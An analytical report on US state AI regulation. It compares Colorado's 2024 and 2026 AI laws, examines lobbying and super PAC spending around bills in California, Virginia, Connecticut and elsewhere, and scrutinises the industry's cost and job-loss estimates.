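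Once Polis had signed SB 24-205, Colorado's strict version would take effect if negotiators failed to agree, whereas in Connecticut failure to agree meant no law. This should have helped consumer groups, who could refuse a weak revision and wait. Their advantage was reduced because legislators could always postpone the start, as they did in August 2025, and because from April 2026 the court order meant that no one would be enforcing the strict law when it started.

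The dates do not fully support crediting the lawsuit with the outcome, since Polis's proposal had already left out the main duties in March. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's intervention probably made it harder for anyone to insist on the original text, but the June 30 deadline would have put pressure on legislators anyway.

### The old and new laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and produces output used in decisions about individuals. The law covers an ADMT when it *materially influences* a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The old test required only that the output could change the outcome. The Denver landlord's tenant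 score would almost certainly meet both tests.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for developers and deployers | None |
| Risk program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None |
| Developer's documentation | Training data, limitations, discrimination risks, testing | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, updates |
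| Reporting discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, type and source of data | Description of the decision and the AI's role within 30 days; data details on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
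| Human review | Appeal, to a human where technically feasible | Review by a trained person with power to change the decision, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Liability for discrimination | The act's own duty, plus existing law | Existing law only, with fault divided between the firms |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

Most of the difference between the two laws is in the first three rows. The 2024 act required the landlord to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool screens out disabled applicants, and most of the landlord's duties to an individual begin after a rejection.

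Applicants also lose some detail because the new act does not require an explanation of the main reasons for a rejection. A landlord might write that a score contributed to the rejection without mentioning the eviction record that lowered the score. The applicant could ask which kinds of data the tool used and where that data came from. She could have a mistaken eviction record corrected and ask a person to reconsider the decision, but she could not demand a different score.

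The new act is more demanding in one respect, because it specifies what a human review must involve. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence, have training for the task and not default to the software's output. This addresses the old worry about rubber-stamping, at least for applicants who can get a review. A landlord can still decline if a review would not be "commercially reasonable", a standard that is very open to dispute.

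The new act covers almost the same areas as the old law, but it drops legal services. Several industries are spared most of its requirements. The act treats insurers as compliant if they fall under Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance, and it exempts most health care providers except when they make employment decisions or decide who gets financial assistance. Small firms have no exemption, but the duties that the old law excused them from no longer exist.

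### Who pays when a tool discriminates

The liability section settles the dispute that ended the 2025 talks. Suppose a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's existing civil rights law, and a court finds that the tenant-scoring tool unlawfully screened out disabled people. The court awards $100,000 and finds the software firm 70 percent at fault and the landlord 30 percent. Under the new act, the firm owes $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. Under the joint liability that Rodriguez proposed in 2025, the applicant could have collected all $100,000 from whichever of them had the money. The new act does not create that right, but it leaves any existing right of that kind unchanged.

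The software firm is not liable under this section if the landlord used the tool in a way the firm had not intended, marketed or contracted for. But the firm cannot use its contract to shift its own share of liability to the landlord, because the act voids such terms. Large vendors often include them, so this ban could matter a great deal to small customers. Each side got something it could have lost if the talks had failed again.

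Enforcement looks modest. The attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation he thinks it can fix, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need less than half of one extra employee.

Apart from a few provisions, such as the rulemaking duties, the new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does the repeal of the 2024 law. Read literally, this left the 2024 law's duties in effect for six months from June 30, 2026, but it made little practical difference because the court order already barred enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP calls the 2024 act "never implemented" in *A view from DC* (2026).

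### Unfinished rules in late 2026

The new law leaves much of its detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law took informal comments until July 13 and filed draft rules on August 11. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft set out when a tool materially influences a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful review. It also extended duties to "midstream" developers, those between the original developer and the final user. The law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the rules would create more work than the statute suggests.

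The old disagreements resumed at a public hearing on October 26. Technology companies, banks and other businesses wanted more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules and a narrower reading of "materially influence". Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind anyone later. His objection was reasonable because Weiser's term was about to end, and Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won the November election to succeed him. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay,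 a children's advocacy group, asked for stronger rules.

As of November 20, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The status of xAI's lawsuit is less clear. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC wrote that the new act might make some or all of the claims moot because the legislature had removed many of the provisions xAI challenged. The suit was apparently still open in early October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

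### Is Colorado a warning to other states?

Colorado never enforced its law, so the law offers little evidence about its effects. Supporters of high-risk bills make this point when opponents cite Colorado as proof that such laws do not work. No Colorado landlord had to show the state an impact assessment, and no court decided what reasonable care required. Colorado's experience therefore does not show whether these duties reduce discrimination, or whether they drive companies away once in force. Companies may have changed their plans because they expected the law to take effect, but they would also have been responding to Polis's promise to rewrite it.

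Opponents have better evidence for the narrower claim that the 2024 text was not ready. Its sponsor tried to rewrite it three times, and Titone helped sponsor the replacement. Legislators had passed the original in four weeks and put off the hardest question, how to divide liability, which any state that copied the text would also have had to resolve.

Commentators agree on the facts but describe the outcome differently. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus toward the real-world outcomes of AI systems. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls the new act a substantive overhaul that abandons burdensome governance requirements. The law firm's description is closer to the text. "Refines" fits the rules on notice and human review, but Colorado dropped the general duty to prevent discrimination.

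Colorado's troubles also came too late to explain most of the failures elsewhere. Lamont first threatened a veto ten days before Polis signed Colorado's bill. Glenn Youngkin's veto in Virginia and the failure of Connecticut's second attempt both came before Colorado's first delay. By early 2025, other governors could have learned from Colorado only that Polis had signed such a bill and immediately asked for changes. That may have made them more cautious, but Lamont's objections were older, and Youngkin had his own partisan and economic reasons.

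The influence on bills from late 2025 onward could be larger, because sponsors could no longer point to a working example. Critics have continued to use the 2024 act since its repeal. In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

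## Who lobbied for and against the bills, and by what means

Business groups opposed Connecticut SB 2, California SB 1047, Virginia HB 2094 and the original Colorado law. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. His theory predicts business opposition even to laws that would do more good than harm.

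Suppose a frontier safety bill would cost five AI companies $4 million each, or $20 million in total, and make California's 39 million residents safer by an amount worth $2 each, or $78 million in total. If defeating the bill takes a $1 million lobbying campaign, any one of the companies would gain by paying for all of it. Funding an equally large campaign in favor would take the full $2 from each of half a million residents. Each resident could also keep the money and still benefit if others paid, which economists call *free riding*.

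The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to lawmaking in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a few companies bear the costs of a law and the whole public shares the benefits, he expected it to pass only if a skilled advocate aroused public concern, often after a scandal or disaster. He called this *entrepreneurial politics*. SB 1047 fits this description well, since its costs fell on the few companies that train the largest models, but Senator Scott Wiener had no AI disaster to point to.

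High-risk bills spread their costs over thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, who should find it hard to organize. But Olson noted that an association can lobby as a by-product if its members already pay dues for other services, as members of chambers of commerce do. The people a high-risk bill would protect have no such association, and they don't know in advance that, for example, a faulty tool will reject them for an apartment next year.

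On this theory, opponents should be well funded, while supporters should depend on existing organizations, such as unions, or on a few rich donors. The theory doesn't explain why companies in the same industry would take opposite sides, as they did on SB 1047.

### The coalitions on SB 1047

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even after Wiener weakened it in August 2024. In a letter dated August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and warned that engineers would leave California. It said states could still make targeted rules on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

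Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to state agencies overseeing safety protocols, it did not name any duty it could not meet.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had a large stake in the bill because its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Much of its case against the bill concerned start-ups. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, it argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect them, because several had raised more than that to train their models. But the bill measured spending on computing power for one model, and a company that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on that.

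The firm had better grounds for objecting to the perjury clause, a new agency's power over the thresholds, and the lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener's amendments later that month addressed all three, at least in part. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organized a letter from start-ups against the bill. Meta and Google also opposed the bill.

Some of the opposition most useful to the industry came from California Democrats in Congress. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to Wiener from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat. Lofgren argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that it neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination. She thought companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. But she supported the whistleblower protections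 and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster.

Lofgren also predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time." The final text only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled, so the requirement would not have covered a start-up's own copy of an open model. Start-ups using a model through the developer's servers would have been exposed, but developers can usually cut off such customers anyway.

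Nancy Pelosi warned against the bill, and other members of California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto it if it passed, which OpenAI called a rare step. Their opposition probably made a veto easier for a Democratic governor.

The bill's supporters had less in common than its opponents. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, two advocacy groups, sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that many leaders and members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. The actor Mark Hamill and the director J.J. Abrams also signed.

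Elon Musk also backed SB 1047, although his company xAI was building models large enough that the bill might have covered them. Two years later, xAI sued to block Colorado's law, so Musk's support for SB 1047 is poor evidence that he favored state regulation in general.

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024, and Wiener made many of them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company then gave the amended bill tentative support in a letter to Newsom, writing that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that it was not certain. This support helped Wiener answer the claim that developers could not accept the bill, but he had to weaken the bill to get it.

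### Opposition from both sides in Virginia

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto HB 2094 on February 19, 2025, more than a month before he vetoed it. It complained that legislators had not checked how the bill fitted with existing laws such as the Virginia Human Rights Act. It also pointed out that HB 2094 lacked the explicit relief for small businesses found in Virginia's consumer privacy law.

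Youngkin heard many such requests. According to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), the leader of another industry-backed group said the bill would turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town."

The main consumer groups did not defend Virginia's bill either. EPIC thought the bill's loopholes made it almost meaningless, was "pleased to see it vetoed", and urged other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports appreciated the bill's intent but told Pluribus News that many companies could have evaded it.

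A consumer group might prefer no law to a weak one because other states could copy the weak one. Virginia passed an industry-approved privacy law in 2021, and most of the 19 states with such laws by 2025 had followed the same framework. If other states had copied HB 2094, consumer groups might have faced its exemptions in those states too.

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, the sponsor, described her work as balancing perspectives that are "often diametrically opposed." She had narrowed the bill partly in response to business groups, but the Chamber still opposed it, and the exemptions lost her the support of groups that wanted a strong law. Her concessions to business would have helped more if she could have secured a promise of neutrality in return.

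### Connecticut's business groups and the supporters of SB 2

In Connecticut, the most visible opponent was CBIA, the state's main business association. It mostly represented firms that would use AI tools rather than build large models, as Olson's by-product theory would predict for a bill on high-risk AI.

Consumer Reports and dozens of Democratic cosponsors supported the 2024 bill. In 2025, the sponsor, James Maroney, dropped the discrimination sections to win Republican votes. The groups most concerned about discrimination then had less reason to fight for the bill, as in Virginia.

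### Letters, testimony, lobbyists and access

OpenAI addressed its letter to Wiener but sent copies to Newsom, the leader of the state Senate and the members of the Assembly, which could put pressure on them too. The letter quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision to withhold AI models from Europe. Because the three letters partly relied on each other or on the same example, their agreement was less independent than it might have seemed to a legislator who received all three.

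Small firms are often better witnesses at hearings than large ones, because legislators sympathize with them and may represent the towns where they operate. Larger organizations therefore like to speak for them. Much of the Chamber's Virginia letter was about small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back the American Innovators Network, an industry group, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Small firms' problems can still be real when larger organizations raise them. HB 2094, for example, did lack an exemption for small firms.

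Registered lobbyists meet legislators and their staff in person, often to propose specific wording. Future Caucus, a network of younger state lawmakers, republished an Associated Press article on legislators who face "an army of full-time lobbyists." Many state legislators work part-time and have few staff, so they may depend on lobbyists to explain how a technical bill would work. Some legislators used to work in technology and need this help less. Two of them, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead Future Caucus's AI task force.

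Lobbyists risk little by asking for amendments, because they can get a bill weakened and still oppose it. OpenAI did roughly this in California. In its letter, it thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement but opposed the resulting bill. Anthropic was unusual in moving toward support after it got changes.

Some people could also make their case directly to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times reports that he listened backstage at a conference while two AI leaders argued about whether he should sign SB 1047. He said his decision on a bill like this can depend on how persuasive the most recent caller was.

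Governor Gavin Newsom's connections to the technology industry went back decades. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the effort to recall him. Those donations came years before SB 1047, so they can't have been payment for its veto, but donors like these may find it easier to get a meeting.

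### What the disclosed spending covers

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's legislature, governor and state agencies from January through June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is the best available figure for lobbying on SB 1047, but it also covers dozens of other policies. The companies probably spent much more on the bills they cared about most, so dividing the total evenly would not give a reliable estimate for SB 1047.

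The total also stops in June, before the August amendments, the final votes and the weeks when Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. It leaves out OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and other opponents, and all spending by the bill's supporters, so it can't be used to compare what the two sides spent on SB 1047.

Even the full $800,000 would have been a small investment compared with the possible penalties. The least expensive model the bill covered would have needed just over $100 million in computing power, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving it would have been about $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz also worried about court orders to shut down or delete a model, which could have cost a company far more.

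### Who paid for the election campaigns

Starting in August 2025, AI companies and investors also spent heavily on elections. They mostly used *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Deseret News (2026) notes that OpenAI itself doesn't donate to political committees. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had raised more than $140 million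 by April 2026.

Meta concentrated on state offices rather than Congress. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, a committee for races around the country, and a second committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. It committed tens of millions of dollars to this effort. The money could affect state AI bills more directly than spending on Congress, but totals for federal races don't include it.

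Public First, the main rival to Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Deseret News reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to help elect lawmakers who favor rules on child safety and transparency. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a Public First nonprofit on the condition that none of the money goes toward elections.

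In June 2026, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress and ran ads for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

By late June, groups that favor safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups that favor lighter regulation, according to figures Fortune cites from the publication Transformer. Under Olson's theory, we would expect the industry's side to spend far more. But a large AI company provided much of the safety groups' money, and the public did not overcome its free-riding problem with millions of small donations.

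Critics in the industry accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic responds that its proposals would spare start-ups because they cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large competitors, however, might still find the rules harder to meet than Anthropic would. Anthropic could also benefit from the rules even if it supports them out of conviction.

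### What the election money bought

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. The super PAC Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

| Race in 2026 | Main AI spending | Result |
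|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
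| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The figures for the last three races come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, somewhat less than Stan does. Estimates for the New York race also differ. NPR reported more than $23 million (WYSU, 2026), while Sledge counted $21.3 million.

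Leading the Future could call Bores's defeat a success, but Micah Lasher, who won the primary, had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers. The campaign against Bores may even have helped him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from leading the race when Leading the Future picked him as its first target.

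Nathan Calvin, who worked to pass SB 1047 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in the view that the attacks helped Bores, and Public First's $15 million must also have helped him. The race doesn't show that either side's money was decisive.

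A high win rate may not show much, since a committee can get one by backing favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI committees modeled themselves on. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, where its money was most likely to matter. Its win rate was therefore 91 percent overall but 56 percent in competitive races.

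The same caution applies to Leading the Future's early results. Its candidates won its first three Republican primaries, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, after it spent at least $500,000 on each race. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) predicted that the winners would almost certainly reach Congress because their districts leaned Republican. But the North Carolina winner was apparently Buckhout, who lost in November.

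After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

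Public hostility to AI is one explanation for the losses. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that November. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline." About three quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate backed by an AI super PAC, though Guardrails Alliance commissioned that poll.

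The other explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans in close races lost whether their AI money came from Leading the Future or Public First. The results therefore can't separate a backlash against AI money from a swing against the president's party.

Some of the money is also hard to trace. According to Sledge's analysis, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which then paid for advertising and consultants. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint in May alleging that this hides the real recipients. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission had too few members to act on the complaint.

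### Doug Fiefia's win in Utah

The industry's clearest defeat in a state race came in a Republican primary in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who once managed a team at Google, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that died after the White House called it unfixable. He then challenged state senator Dan McCay, who thought it was good that the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*.

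Fiefia won the primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5 percent, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). PYMNTS, summarizing a Politico article, reports that Leading the Future had supported McCay but doesn't give an amount. If the network spent little, the result is weaker evidence that its spending was ineffective.

Fiefia had criticized AI super PACs during the campaign, but voters had other reasons to replace McCay. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed his loss on high prices and his sponsorship of about $1 billion in subsidies for professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. A political consultant said McCay had also angered conservatives by trying to change the state flag. Fiefia said voters mostly raised affordability, growth and protecting children online.

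Two other prominent Republican legislators lost that night, including the Senate president, Stuart Adams. *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (Ballard, 2026) links his defeat to his support for a huge data center. Adams trailed the winner of a three-way race by 9 percentage points, while McCay lost by 39, so a general mood against incumbents probably doesn't fully explain McCay's defeat.

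Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could defy the White House and the industry on AI and still win a primary easily, though not that the issue won him the race. Other legislators may care more that he won than why, because a threat to fund their opponents works only if they believe the money could unseat them. Fiefia now plans to revive his bill.

### Did lobbying change the outcomes?

Leading the Future can't have caused the best-known failures, because the network didn't exist when Newsom and Youngkin vetoed their states' bills or when SB 2 failed for the second time. If outside pressure stopped those bills, it must have come through ordinary lobbying, personal access or the prospect of future donations.

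Ordinary lobbying clearly affected the bills' text. Wiener changed SB 1047 after Anthropic and others asked him to, and Maldonado took business groups' comments into account in her final version. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the vetoes. Teri Olle, whose group cosponsored SB 1047, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. CBIA partly credited business opposition with stopping SB 2. Both had reasons to emphasize lobbying. For Olle, blaming lobbying made the veto look less like a judgment on the bill, and CBIA's members pay it to lobby.

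Newsom's history suggests that he needed little persuading to veto SB 1047. He praised rapid adoption of technology in his 2013 book, *Citizenville*. He has said that his interest in government began partly with a city rule requiring a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. He had already vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and he vetoed another version the same weekend as SB 1047.

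But Newsom sometimes sided against the industry. In 2024 he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors, over the objections of a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. When another trade group sued over a children's online privacy law he had signed in 2022, he complained directly to technology executives. He seems to have been more willing to regulate when children were at risk than when a bill might slow a new technology.

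The veto messages offer some further evidence. Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone, so he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. His demand for rules based on evidence and the worry about open models he expressed before the veto were closer to Lofgren's letter. Youngkin made both of the Chamber's main points, about small firms and existing laws. He could have taken them from the Chamber, but a Republican governor's staff could also have thought of them on their own.

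Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying information, arguments and staff work. This could reconcile the two views. On this account, the industry may not have changed Newsom's mind, but its letters gave him reasons to cite, and the Democrats in Congress gave him political cover.

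Even if lobbying has an effect, it may decide only a few cases. Suppose governors would veto 80 of 100 comprehensive AI bills without lobbying and 90 with it. Lobbyists would have opposed all 90 bills and could claim credit for every veto, but lobbying would have changed only 10 outcomes. Nobody knows the real numbers, and two vetoes are far too few to estimate them.

The industry's influence also seems to depend on how much the public cares. PYMNTS reports that by September 2026 lawmakers increasingly saw a fight with the industry as an electoral advantage, and that groups favoring tougher rules could afford a permanent presence in state capitals. Technology lobbyists were moving from trying to block state laws to asking for consistent ones. Wilson's theory would predict such a change once public concern rises. An AI company helped pay for this change, which Wilson might not have expected.

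## The economic arguments and the evidence for them

Opponents' main economic claims about comprehensive AI bills were that the bills would cost companies too much, drive them out of the state, hurt small firms most, add to a patchwork of state laws, and duplicate existing laws. The bills would certainly have cost companies something, and existing law does ban much of the discrimination the bills addressed. The other claims have less support. Most of the figures are predictions about laws that never took effect, and they depend heavily on a few assumptions.

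### Where the $30 million figure for Virginia came from

After Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, lawyers' summaries repeated that the bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Ogletree Deakins credits the number to unnamed "industry analysts", and National Law Review gives no source for it.

The most likely source is Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, but the figure it publicized was about ten times as large. Five days before the veto, its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (Cardinal News, 2025) that complying with the bill could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. CIO Dive repeats that figure and dates the coalition's analysis to February 2025. Neither article explains how the coalition calculated it.

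In his article, Kovacevich values Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, and $290 million is 17 percent of that, which may be where the figure came from. The same percentage was prominent in the debate over the European Union's AI Act. In 2021, a study for the European Commission estimated that the act could add about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk AI system if the company had none of the required safeguards in place. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. When critics applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, some of the study's researchers objected that this greatly exaggerated the cost.

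If Chamber of Progress borrowed the European percentage, both Virginia figures could come from the same calculation. Applying 17 percent to the whole sector gives $291 million. Applying it to the 10 percent of the sector that might be high-risk gives $29 million, or "nearly $30 million". A misplaced decimal point would also explain the gap. This reconstruction is a guess, but it shows how much the total depends on the share of the sector counted.

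| Share of the $1.71 billion sector covered | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | $291 million |
| 10% | 17% | $29 million |
| 5% | 17% | $15 million |
| 10% | 5% | $9 million |

Seventeen percent is probably too high for HB 2094, which required much less of developers than the European law. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* counts nine technical requirements for each high-risk system under the EU act, plus ten obligations for the company that builds it. The Virginia bill had two obligations for developers and three for deployers, and companies could meet most of them by following an industry standard. Kovacevich also wrote that each model update would add costs, but according to CSIS, an update would have counted only if it was deliberate and created a new risk of discrimination.

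The calculation could also be too low, because the landlords, lenders and employers that use AI tools are mostly outside the AI sector, yet HB 2094 required more of them than of developers. A better estimate would multiply the cost per firm by the number of firms the bill covered.

The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, warned that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. At those rates, $29 million would cover between 58 and 2,900 small businesses. If the bill had applied to 2,000 small businesses, they would have paid between $20 million and $1 billion a year, a range too wide to be much use to a governor.

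The number of firms is just as uncertain, because the bill covered only tools whose output was the "principal basis" of a decision. If nine in ten of those 2,000 firms had a person seriously review the output, only 200 would have had to comply, and the estimated total cost would fall to between $2 million and $100 million. The reviewers' time would also cost money, although many firms already pay someone to make these decisions.

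Two provisions would have lowered the cost per firm. A single impact assessment could cover several comparable systems, as Ogletree Deakins explained while the bill was pending. According to *Victory in Virginia*, a post that welcomed the bill's passage, a company could also reuse an assessment it had completed for an equivalent law elsewhere. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a committee they supported the amended bill.

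So HB 2094 would have imposed real compliance costs, but neither $30 million nor $290 million is a reliable measure of them.

### The job-loss estimates for Colorado

The most detailed estimates concern Colorado's 2024 law. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) predicted that the state could lose 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of economic output in 2030 because of the law's effect on the technology sector. They published the study in August 2025, the month legislators met in special session to reconsider the law. They work for the Common Sense Institute, which promotes free enterprise and was founded by business and community leaders. The study's description of its authors and methods names no sponsor.

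Young and colleagues began with venture capital. An earlier study by Jia, Jin and Wagman had found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to the United States after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Young and colleagues used its estimates that deals fell by at least 17 percent and the amount raised per deal fell by up to 39.6 percent.

They then expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026. At the state's usual rate of $10,426 of venture capital for every $1 million of output, that growth would attract about $292 million in new venture investment. A 17 percent cut would remove $50 million of that investment. They put this loss into a model of the regional economy, which predicted 328 fewer jobs in 2030 than without the law. With the 39.6 percent figure instead, the model predicted 764 fewer jobs.

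The increase from 764 to 30,359 depends on the assumption that the law would also cut the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth by 40 percent. The European study doesn't support that assumption. A start-up that raises 40 percent less money may well grow more slowly, but most of the technology sector consists of established businesses that don't depend on venture capital.

| Assumption by Young and colleagues | Fewer jobs in 2030 |
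|---|---|
| Growth in venture investment falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| Technology sector's contribution to growth falls by 40% | 30,359 |
| Personnel costs rise by about $99 million statewide | 1,480 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

Even if the European percentages apply to Colorado, the two lowest estimates could be too low, because Young and colleagues applied those percentages only to the growth in venture capital, while the European study found a fall in investment as a whole. But the effect in Colorado should have been smaller than in Europe, because Colorado's law covered AI in eight kinds of decisions, while the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data.

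The largest estimate, about 40,000 jobs, assumes that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Young and colleagues call this assumption "highly conservative" and chose it partly because they had little data. One percent of production costs is a lot to spend on paperwork for a few AI tools. It would be $50,000 a year for a landlord with $5 million in annual costs, and $10 million for a hospital system with $1 billion. If costs rose by only 0.1 percent, the model would probably predict closer to 4,000 jobs.

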